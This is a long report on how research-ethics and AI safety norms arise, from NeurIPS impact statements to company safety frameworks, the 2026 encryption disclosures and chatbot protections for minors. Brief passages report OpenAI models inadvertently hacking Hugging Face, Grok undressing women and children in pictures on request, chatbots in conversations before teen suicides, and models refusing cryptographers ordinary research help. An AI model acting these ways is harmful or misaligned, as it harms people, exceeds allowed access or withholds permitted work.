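NeurIPS was the first major machine learning conference to make a version of Hecht's idea compulsory. For its 2020 meeting, every paper had to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their work was very theoretical. The organisers asked reviewers to check whether the section was adequate, but a poor one was not enough to get a paper rejected.

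NeurIPS also introduced a separate ethics review, led by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes the organisers' account. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and if it was technically strong, it went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Of more than 9,400 submissions, 13 reached that stage. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly. The blogger thought the four rejections could be justified, but noted that outsiders couldn't see the criteria and that enforcing ethics can be hard to separate from rejecting papers whose questions reviewers dislike.

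Researchers disagreed strongly about the new section. In a survey presented at a NeurIPS workshop that December, one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", while others welcomed the chance to reflect. Gabriel thought the statements were better than one would expect from a technical audience, and sensed relief among researchers who had been treating these worries as a private moral crisis. During the debate Joe Redmon, who created the widely used object-detection program YOLO, said he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military and surveillance uses. He had already objected to those uses in a 2018 paper, before the rule existed.

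### What the authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2020. The average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest statement was two words, "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337. About 10 percent of the papers effectively opted out, including 25 percent of theory papers and 1 percent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Most theory papers included a statement even though NeurIPS had told theorists they could decline.

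Ashurst and colleagues counted words to estimate how much authors discussed harms. On average, each statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The averages were 1.3 for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation". Authors seem to have written more about benefits than harms, but the measure is crude, since "negative" has technical meanings in machine learning and an author can describe a harm without using any of these words. Ashurst and colleagues also cite Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 statements more closely and found that authors discussed effects such as lost privacy, changes in employment and environmental damage, with varying precision and certainty. Some authors also recommended ways to reduce the harm.

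Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) found that only 1 percent of 100 highly cited papers published at NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) before the rule discussed possible negative effects. This is only a rough baseline, since the sample isn't equivalent to the 2020 one. Some of the 2020 statements also mentioned only benefits. Still, the rule clearly made authors write about a subject that almost none of them had discussed in print.

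Authors probably would not have continued writing ethics statements voluntarily. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reviewed recent papers and found that authors often wrote no statement, or wrote one that didn't engage with the ethical implications of their work. Requirements work much better, at least for getting authors to include a section. The ACL's conferences have required a section on limitations since 2022, and *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that only 95 of about 16,000 papers lacked a dedicated one.

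### The checklist, and reviewers who disagreed

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over where to discuss it. The new checklist covered reproducibility, data and limitations, and included one question about whether the authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Answering "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection. The discussion of harms now had to fit within the page limit, which the conference raised from eight to nine, so it competed with the results for space. Authors could also leave the checklist out of the published paper.

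In 2021 NeurIPS expanded its ethics review and began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers it was unlikely to accept, because the organisers wanted to educate authors.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,400 | A few dozen, of which 13 had an ethics review | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
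| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not reported |

The last two rows use the submission and flag counts from NeurIPS (2023). The ethics chairs' report on 2022 gives a total of 500 flagged papers.

Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, found that reviewers were inconsistent in flagging papers for ethics review. In an experiment that year, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. Reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but flagged both copies of only three papers. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one such match, so the flags were not random, but whether a paper received an ethics review depended mostly on which reviewers read it.

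When two ethics reviewers examined the same paper, they disagreed on whether it raised an ethical issue about 26 percent of the time, and both found no issue about 35 percent of the time. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers only because they disliked them. Others had failed to flag papers on generating faces or voices, which the organisers found late in the process by searching for keywords.

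That search also found papers that used datasets their owners had withdrawn, including MS-Celeb-1M and the Duke footage. In 2022 NeurIPS added a list of such datasets to its guidelines (Luccioni, Raji et al., *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, 2022). The list is a modest version of the central register that critics of the face datasets had wanted, and it binds only people who submit to NeurIPS.

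In 2023, reviewers flagged 11 percent of papers in the datasets track for ethics review, down from 25 percent. The ethics chairs saw the drop as an encouraging sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers may instead have learned to flag fewer harmless papers, since 50 of the 81 dataset papers that went to ethics review in 2022 had no apparent problem.

### Can authors foresee the harm?

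The most common objection to the norm is that researchers can't predict what others will do with their work. Hecht and colleagues expected this objection and replied that researchers already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, especially in grant applications. They also thought many harms were easy to foresee, since it had been obvious for years that self-driving vehicles could put drivers out of work.

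The reply is convincing for applied research but less so for theory, where authors often promise no social benefit. NeurIPS later made roughly the same distinction. Under its checklist guidance, printed in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a paper on how similar language models' answers are, researchers who have improved an image generator can legitimately mention deepfakes, but those who have found a faster general method for training neural networks don't need to.

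Hecht and colleagues predicted that authors would write boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than silence. *Artificial Hivemind* answered the checklist's question about the NeurIPS code of ethics by repeating it as a statement, though it discussed broader impacts in an appendix. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* argued that a long, tedious checklist teaches researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy, and proposed that authors write their statement a week before the paper is due.

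*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) objected that conferences intervene only when the research is finished, after the researchers have chosen their data, models and methods. It proposed that the researchers' own institution review each project at the start. That seems to be when a review could do the most good, but a conference can also reach people whose employers have no such review.

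### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not a separate section. Its code of ethics, in force since 2023, tells authors not to use surveillance to predict characteristics such as race or sexuality, and not to use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them. The conference also refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook allows the organisers to revoke the publication of a paper that breaks the code, though they rarely do. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive and says that only gross violations may lead to rejection.

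ICML adopted a separate impact statement as NeurIPS was moving away from one. In 2023 it asked authors questions based on the NeurIPS checklist, and by 2024 it required an impact statement outside the page limit. It also supplied a ready-made text for authors with little to say, as *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) described. In 2026 ICML still let authors copy this text word for word. It says that the work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hecht and colleagues had tolerated saying this little as a lapse, but ICML now officially allows it, although it warns authors that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper.

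ICML has also narrowed the risks that authors must address. Under its 2024 rules, *Publication Ethics*, authors had to explain their decisions whenever their methods, applications or data carried risks. Under the current version, *Research Ethics*, they need to address only risks directly associated with the work, and needn't deal fully with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. However, they must now consider the EU's AI Act, including its ban on building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping.

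The other two conferences where AI researchers most often aim to publish are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and CVPR, the main computer vision conference. Bengio and colleagues counted both among the conferences that had taken steps on ethics by 2021.

Language models make boilerplate much easier to produce. ICML lets authors use them for writing, and NeurIPS doesn't ask authors to report help with editing. It is unknown how many impact statements come from a model, but the statements authors write about their own use of AI are a close parallel. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found such disclosures in 64 percent of ICLR submissions, and 95 submissions to the 2026 conference contained an identical one. That text could just as easily have come from a shared template as from a chatbot. Either way, researchers who copy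 a statement about their own work are unlikely to put more effort into considering how others might use their results.

### Where the norm came from

No single scandal produced this norm. Gabriel, who ran the ethics review at NeurIPS, said he didn't think "one specific paper served as a tipping point" for it. The organisers expected that without a process some troubling paper would get through. The Menlo Report was similarly motivated by worry about a crisis that hadn't happened yet. Gabriel can't speak for everyone who decided on the impact statements, but his account fits the proposal's history.

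Smaller disputes put pressure on the field. In December 2019 Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Google, attacked a NeurIPS paper on generating faces from voice recordings, partly because it treated gender as a physical trait. At the same meeting a student told the organisers he was heartbroken to find an NSA booth among the sponsors, and the treasurer replied that the conference had no policy for excluding sponsors. Researchers mostly argued among themselves, on Twitter and in conference halls, and few outsiders demanded an answer. Hecht thought the Twitter disputes made an impression because most researchers don't want to be the subject of one.

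The content of the norm came mostly from deliberation. Hecht's group worked out its proposal over months, and the NeurIPS organisers revised their rule after a survey, a workshop and a trial with volunteers. Years of bad news about technology, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal, prompted the proposal and probably made it easier to accept. Without Cambridge Analytica, the proposal would probably have appeared in much the same form.

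The norm also spread without another scandal. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up ethics reviews of their own projects and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason.

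## How AI safety norms have formed so far

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers didn't intend. A conference can reject a paper, but the most capable AI models come from a few companies that don't need a program committee's approval. Most AI safety norms therefore began as company promises, and only some have become law.

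| Norm | Date | What it requires | Followed public harm? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | Cooperation on safety, human control of AI | No | Nobody |
| Staged release of GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Publishing a risky model in steps and watching for misuse | No | Nobody |
| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Tests for dangerous abilities, with safeguards that depend on the results | No | The company, and California since January 2026 |
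| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Giving a model with strong hacking skills to selected defenders first | No | The company |
| Secrecy about new attacks on encryption | December 2026 | Telling the government first and withholding the methods | No | The companies; the government's power is unclear |
| Protection of minors from chatbot harm | From October 2024 | Parental controls, limits on chat, suicide protocols | Yes | The companies, and California since January 2026 |
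| EU ban on "nudification" apps | 2 December 2026 | No AI tools that undress people in pictures without consent | Yes | EU and national regulators |

### Early principles and GPT-2

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, gathered AI researchers and others at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. The institute published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. Under these principles, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, keep people in control of AI systems, and put strict controls on any AI that improves itself. Thousands of people signed, but as with the cryptographers' Copenhagen resolution, signing did not commit them to changing their own work.

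In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics accused OpenAI of courting publicity and making its results hard to check. Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica of the full model in August, and from then on the delay no longer kept such a model from the public.

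### Thresholds under competition

Company safety frameworks tie precautions to what a model can do. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have particular safeguards in place before it continues developing or deploying the model. Anthropic published the first major framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

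Two of these companies have weakened their frameworks, and both gave competition as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic now promises a delay only in much narrower circumstances.

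A California act that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it, so regulators can penalize a company for breaking its commitments but can't require stronger ones.

The thresholds still affect what companies release. On 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. It did so while preparing to sell shares to the public, when it had an obvious reason to release as much as possible. (It also had a reason to look responsible.)

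Anthropic had gone further in April. It judged Claude Mythos Preview to be a leap in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In June, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

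In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs, and that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. In August, companies signed a letter predicting many more AI-driven attacks. OpenAI's framework had included a "critical" level for cybersecurity since 2023, so the July incident may not explain the company's caution over Astra a few weeks later.

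### The encryption findings of December 2026

The newest norm concerns attacks on encryption. Companies published such work until the summer of 2026. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also described a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

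Outsiders could check at least some of this. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who had signed the 2014 open letter on surveillance, explained how in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Anyone can test a full attack, like the one on HAWK, by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers keys. A faster but still impractical attack, like the one on AES, is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts must still check that it proves the right theorem.

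In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies didn't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

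The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised more safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and rescheduled the move of their own systems to the new standards for the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

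This resembles responsible disclosure in computer security, but there a product's maker can usually repair a flaw in weeks, and the researcher who reported it then publishes. Nobody can repair a weakness in mathematics, so everyone has to switch to different algorithms. The companies gave no date for publication, and outsiders have nothing to run or check, though they do have some confirmation from Britain. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms, and his agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels.

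The arrangement took shape in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

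The public first heard of it on 2 December, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged the most sensitive government networks to hurry. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them common on websites. Eight companies backed a faster switch the same day, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the eight, had received a briefing. He told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods, could be at risk.

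### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted a small team that coordinated closely with it to do any further work, according to Faisal's summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). VandeHei separately reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

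On 8 December the agency disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). An agency can ask for a halt to one kind of mathematics and still truthfully deny that it is slowing AI. The NSA probably did make the request, since several news organisations reported it and the agency did not specifically deny it. The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement, but they wrote that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

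They took that point from Shafi Goldwasser, who had helped to give secure encryption its mathematical definition in 1982. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separated two things that the word "caution" can cover. One is care over disclosure, which Goldwasser supports when defenders need time to respond. The other is slowing the research itself, which Goldwasser opposes for two reasons:

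1. People can trust a cryptographic system only if it has survived serious attempts to break it. An attack that researchers find early is part of how the system earns trust, and stopping the search leaves the weakness in place.
2. Nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a handful of companies. If legitimate researchers stop, adversaries can still find the same thing.

Goldwasser's example was research that Anthropic published on 30 November on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. The new quantum attack would need astronomical resources against deployed systems, and it doesn't improve on known attacks that use ordinary computers. It therefore gives designers useful information at little risk. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article states, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography,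 but her argument doesn't depend on it.

The case for a pause is stronger than this reply allows. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the companies' work. Goldwasser's second reason covers adversaries who make the discovery themselves, but not those who steal it. And if finding a practical attack takes an unreleased model and enormous computing power, few others can do it yet, so a pause might allow more time for the switch. The main disagreement is over how much time. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third laboratory somewhere else may not be far behind. Britain's deadline for moving its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and a pause would have to last a long time to cover that.

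Some people who accepted delaying the release of details also criticized secrecy. Soghoian argued that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for it instead of the NSA, whose role in the Dual EC affair many cryptographers remember. Castro (2026) warned in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

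Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports in his essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that leading models have begun to refuse his colleagues help with ordinary research, in some cases with work they would have helped with only weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic announced sweeping new restrictions on cryptographic use. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the NSA could gain the control over independent research that it has repeatedly sought over half a century. Under the review of the 1980s, an author could ignore the agency's advice and publish, whereas a researcher whose AI model refuses a request can only work without it or find another model.

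This makes the norm unusually binding on people who had no say in it, and much vaguer for the companies that made it. VandeHei compared the NSA's role in checking unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He thought this was sensible governance, and it may be, but it's hard for outsiders to tell what the rule is or whether a company has broken it.

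A few companies and a government agency worked out the norm among themselves because they foresaw a harm. It didn't come from open discussion in the field or from a scandal, since no harm had occurred and most of the decisions came before the publicity.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Protections for young users of chatbots are much more clearly linked to public harm. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and it announced new safety measures for minors at about the same time. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

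The companies connected the changes with the cases in their own documents. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which mentioned recent "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. In the post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. In October, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons.

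California has made some protections for chatbot users compulsory. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the state's law on companion chatbots, cited the death of a 14-year-old in Florida when arguing for it. Since 1 January 2026 the law has required companies to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Such deaths showed where existing protections failed and gave legislators a reason to write some of them into law. The idea that a chatbot should protect a suicidal user was older, since OpenAI had already trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm.

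### Sexual images and the EU ban

Apps that use AI to undress people in photographs have existed since at least 2019, when the maker of one called DeepNude withdrew it within days of press coverage. Others replaced it. Around New Year 2026, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to undress women and children in pictures, and it often complied. The European Commission opened an investigation that January.

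When the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, they did not include a ban on nudification apps. Governments and parliamentarians added one in the months after the Grok affair, and it also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. Campaigners had complained about these apps for years, so the affair probably explains the timing of the ban and much of the political will behind it, but it didn't reveal anything new about the harm.

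The same amendments also show how competition can weaken a norm after it becomes law. The Commission wanted to simplify the rules to make European companies more competitive. The Omnibus banned one visible abuse but postponed the Act's much broader duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Norms inside a company depend partly on employees being able to report problems. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

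The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information while raising a legitimate concern, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more to OpenAI. After two months, it is too early to know whether the case will make employees more cautious or lead to firmer protection for contact with outside evaluators.

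### A proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founders, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but only after a company had shown that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next, so a model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

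Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. This can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something far more dangerous.

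Kaplan objects to how the limit would be measured, but he described the problem a shared limit is meant to solve when he defended Anthropic's retreat in February. If one company can't reasonably stop while its rivals continue, a promise to stop has to cover the rivals too. The proposal doesn't yet bind any company, and neither side has said who would check the figures.

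## Do shocks produce lasting norms, and what follows for AI safety

OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on AI without waiting for a disaster. Some people who work on AI safety doubt that governments or companies will accept strict limits until one happens. Computing's history since 2013 provides a rough test of that doubt, because it includes scandals that changed rules, scandals that changed almost nothing, and rules that researchers wrote before anyone outside the field was angry.

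### The cases side by side

The table's columns are the five places where a change in ethics can show up. The table includes Tuskegee because people often cite it as the precedent. The bottom row covers rules that came mainly from deliberation: the Menlo Report, impact statements at AI conferences and ethics review at language-processing conferences.

| Case | Public statements | Binding rules | Practice | Enforcement | Lasted five years? |
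|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee, 1972 | Codes already existed | Congress wrote committee review into law | Committee review already common | Loss of federal money | Yes |
| Dual EC, 2013 | NIST advised against it within a week | NIST dropped it and changed its procedures | Probably little use since | Federal certification | Yes |
| Internet engineers after Snowden, 2013 | "Pervasive monitoring is an attack" | Designers must be able to say how they considered it | Far more encryption, partly for other reasons | Weak | Yes |
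| Academic cryptographers after Snowden | Open letter, Copenhagen resolution | None | Some new projects, no clear general shift | None | The words did |
| Language processing after Snowden | A few individuals | None that trace to Snowden | No known change | None | Nothing to test |
| Facebook emotion experiment, 2014 | Journal's expression of concern | None | Researchers still split over consent in 2015 | None | Nothing to test |
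| Cambridge Analytica, 2018: researchers | Guidelines already under way | None for academics' own companies | More care with users' data, less respect for platforms' terms | Regulators penalised Kogan and the companies | Guidelines did |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018: platforms | Promises to protect users | Stricter terms for access to data | Many studies became impossible | Platforms cut researchers off | Yes |
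| Face datasets, 2019 | One apology | A list of withdrawn datasets at NeurIPS | Researchers kept using copies | NeurIPS only | Withdrawals did, but so did the use |
| Face recognition pledges, 2020 | Three companies' promises | The companies' own sales rules | Two police bans held, narrowly defined | The companies themselves | Mostly |
| Linux patches, 2021 | Conferences' ethics guidance | Ethics committees at three of four conferences | More discussion of ethics, a rise that began earlier | Chairs can reject papers | Yes, just |
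| Rules from deliberation | Detailed principles | Few, until conferences adopted them | Authors write more, often boilerplate | Occasional rejections | Yes, sometimes diluted |

Scandals most easily change public statements, and almost every row of the table has some. Outside enforcement is rarer, and appears where an organisation already controlled something that researchers or companies needed, such as federal money, a certificate, a place in a conference's proceedings or access to data.

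The deliberated rules in the bottom row have lasted about as well as the ones that followed scandals, and some of them are enforced, which suggests that lasting norms don't require a scandal. NeurIPS and the language-processing conferences have both rejected papers on ethical grounds, and no single scandal explains either process. Scandals do bring change faster. NIST acted within days, while it took ten years for a leading security conference to mention the Menlo Report in a call for papers.

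### What theories of norm change predict

The political scientist John Kingdon developed his theory of policy change from interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three streams of activity that mostly run separately: problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and politics, which includes who holds power and what officials believe about the public mood. Policy can change when the three meet, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that a crisis can open the window by bringing a problem to officials' attention.

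Attention usually moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist already. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* describes how Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs", people who push for a particular change, "lie in wait" for a problem that suits their existing solution. If Kingdon is right, the rule that follows a scandal should have been written before it, and a scandal with no proposal ready should lead to talk but no new rule.

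Most of the cases in the table fit Kingdon's account. Committee review, encrypted web traffic and ethics disclosure at security conferences all existed before the scandals that strengthened them. The cryptographers in Copenhagen had a cause but no draft rule for their conferences, and they passed a resolution. The poorest fit is Facebook's decision in April 2018 to cut off data on events, groups and pages, since there is no known plan for it from before the scandal. Kingdon was writing about Congress, where change needs a coalition, whereas a company can act without one.

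Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event" so that researchers could measure it. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a potential focusing event in Birkland's sense is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular place or community or reveals that it could, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper, Birkland added that an event may produce no change at all. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't create policy by itself. This is very close to the weaker version of the claim about computing's scandals.

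Birkland's early work looked for an event's effects over the following two years, though he accepts that some take much longer. The big decisions in these cases came within that period. Facebook cut off data within three weeks of the Cambridge Analytica reports, the internet's engineers published their declaration on monitoring eleven months after the first Snowden story, and Congress passed the National Research Act just under two years after the Tuskegee article. Carrying out the decisions took far longer. The Belmont Report came almost seven years after the Tuskegee article, and encrypting most of the web took about as long after the first Snowden story.

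DeLeo and colleagues cite research which found that a single event seldom opens a window for change, and that windows open as experience of a problem builds up. The computing cases fit this fairly well. The press reported the Cambridge Analytica harvest in 2015 to little effect, and the security conferences had already argued over the Encore censorship study before the Linux patches arrived. The facial recognition disputes fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly, since people did not all learn of the problem at once. The one sudden change, the companies' pledges of June 2020, followed the murder of George Floyd, which had nothing to do with facial recognition.

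Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who study international relations, divide the life of a norm into stages. A few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first try to persuade others, usually from within an organisation. If enough influential members of the group accept the norm, it passes a tipping point and spreads by imitation, because the others want to look legitimate and be well thought of. Eventually people follow it without thinking. The process can stall at any stage, and it can be slow. It took more than eighty years, up to 1930, for twenty countries to give women the vote, and then some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

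They were writing about states, but computing shows a similar pattern. Farrell, Rogaway, Fort, Buolamwini and Hecht's group were all entrepreneurs in this sense, and most of them had started work before any scandal helped them. Imitation also spread norms. USENIX Security asked authors to disclose ethics review in 2013, and the other three leading security conferences had added ethics wording by 2017, with only the small Encore dispute in between. Few of computing's norms have reached the last stage. Encrypting web traffic probably has, but impact statements haven't, given that ICML supplies a ready-made text for authors with nothing to add.

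Sikkink and Margaret Keck also argued that norms spread most easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the path from cause to victim is short. That would explain why Tuskegee produced a law while the unconsenting people in face datasets got so little protection. It would also explain why AI companies and legislators acted after teenagers' suicides. Web encryption is an exception. It spread even though the harm of bulk surveillance is abstract to most people, because browser makers and engineers could encrypt traffic without persuading the public.

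In *On Scandal*, the sociologist Ari Adut defines scandal as "the disruptive publicity of transgression" and argues that there is no direct relationship between breaking a rule and causing a scandal. Wrongs that people know about cause no scandal if nobody publicises them. For example, it was no secret that most French politicians of the twentieth century relied on illegal funds. But in the 1990s, investigators suddenly placed at least 900 elected officials under examination, and the judiciary, long subordinate to the executive, gained a degree of independence from it.

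If Adut is right, when a scandal breaks should depend more on publicity and rivalry than on the amount of harm. This was true at Tuskegee, where the doctors had published their results for decades before the scandal. Dual EC and the Facebook harvest were also known about before they became scandals. Adut also points out that people who expect a scandal will work to prevent one. Some contributors to the Menlo Report did this, as did the organisers of the NeurIPS ethics review. Their rules count as deliberation, but fear of a scandal helped keep the deliberation going, so the bottom row of the table is less independent of the others than it looks.

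### Creation, selection or a shift of power

These theories allow three hypotheses. A scandal might create a norm, select among norms that people have already drafted, or mainly shift power to whoever controls data, standards or publication.

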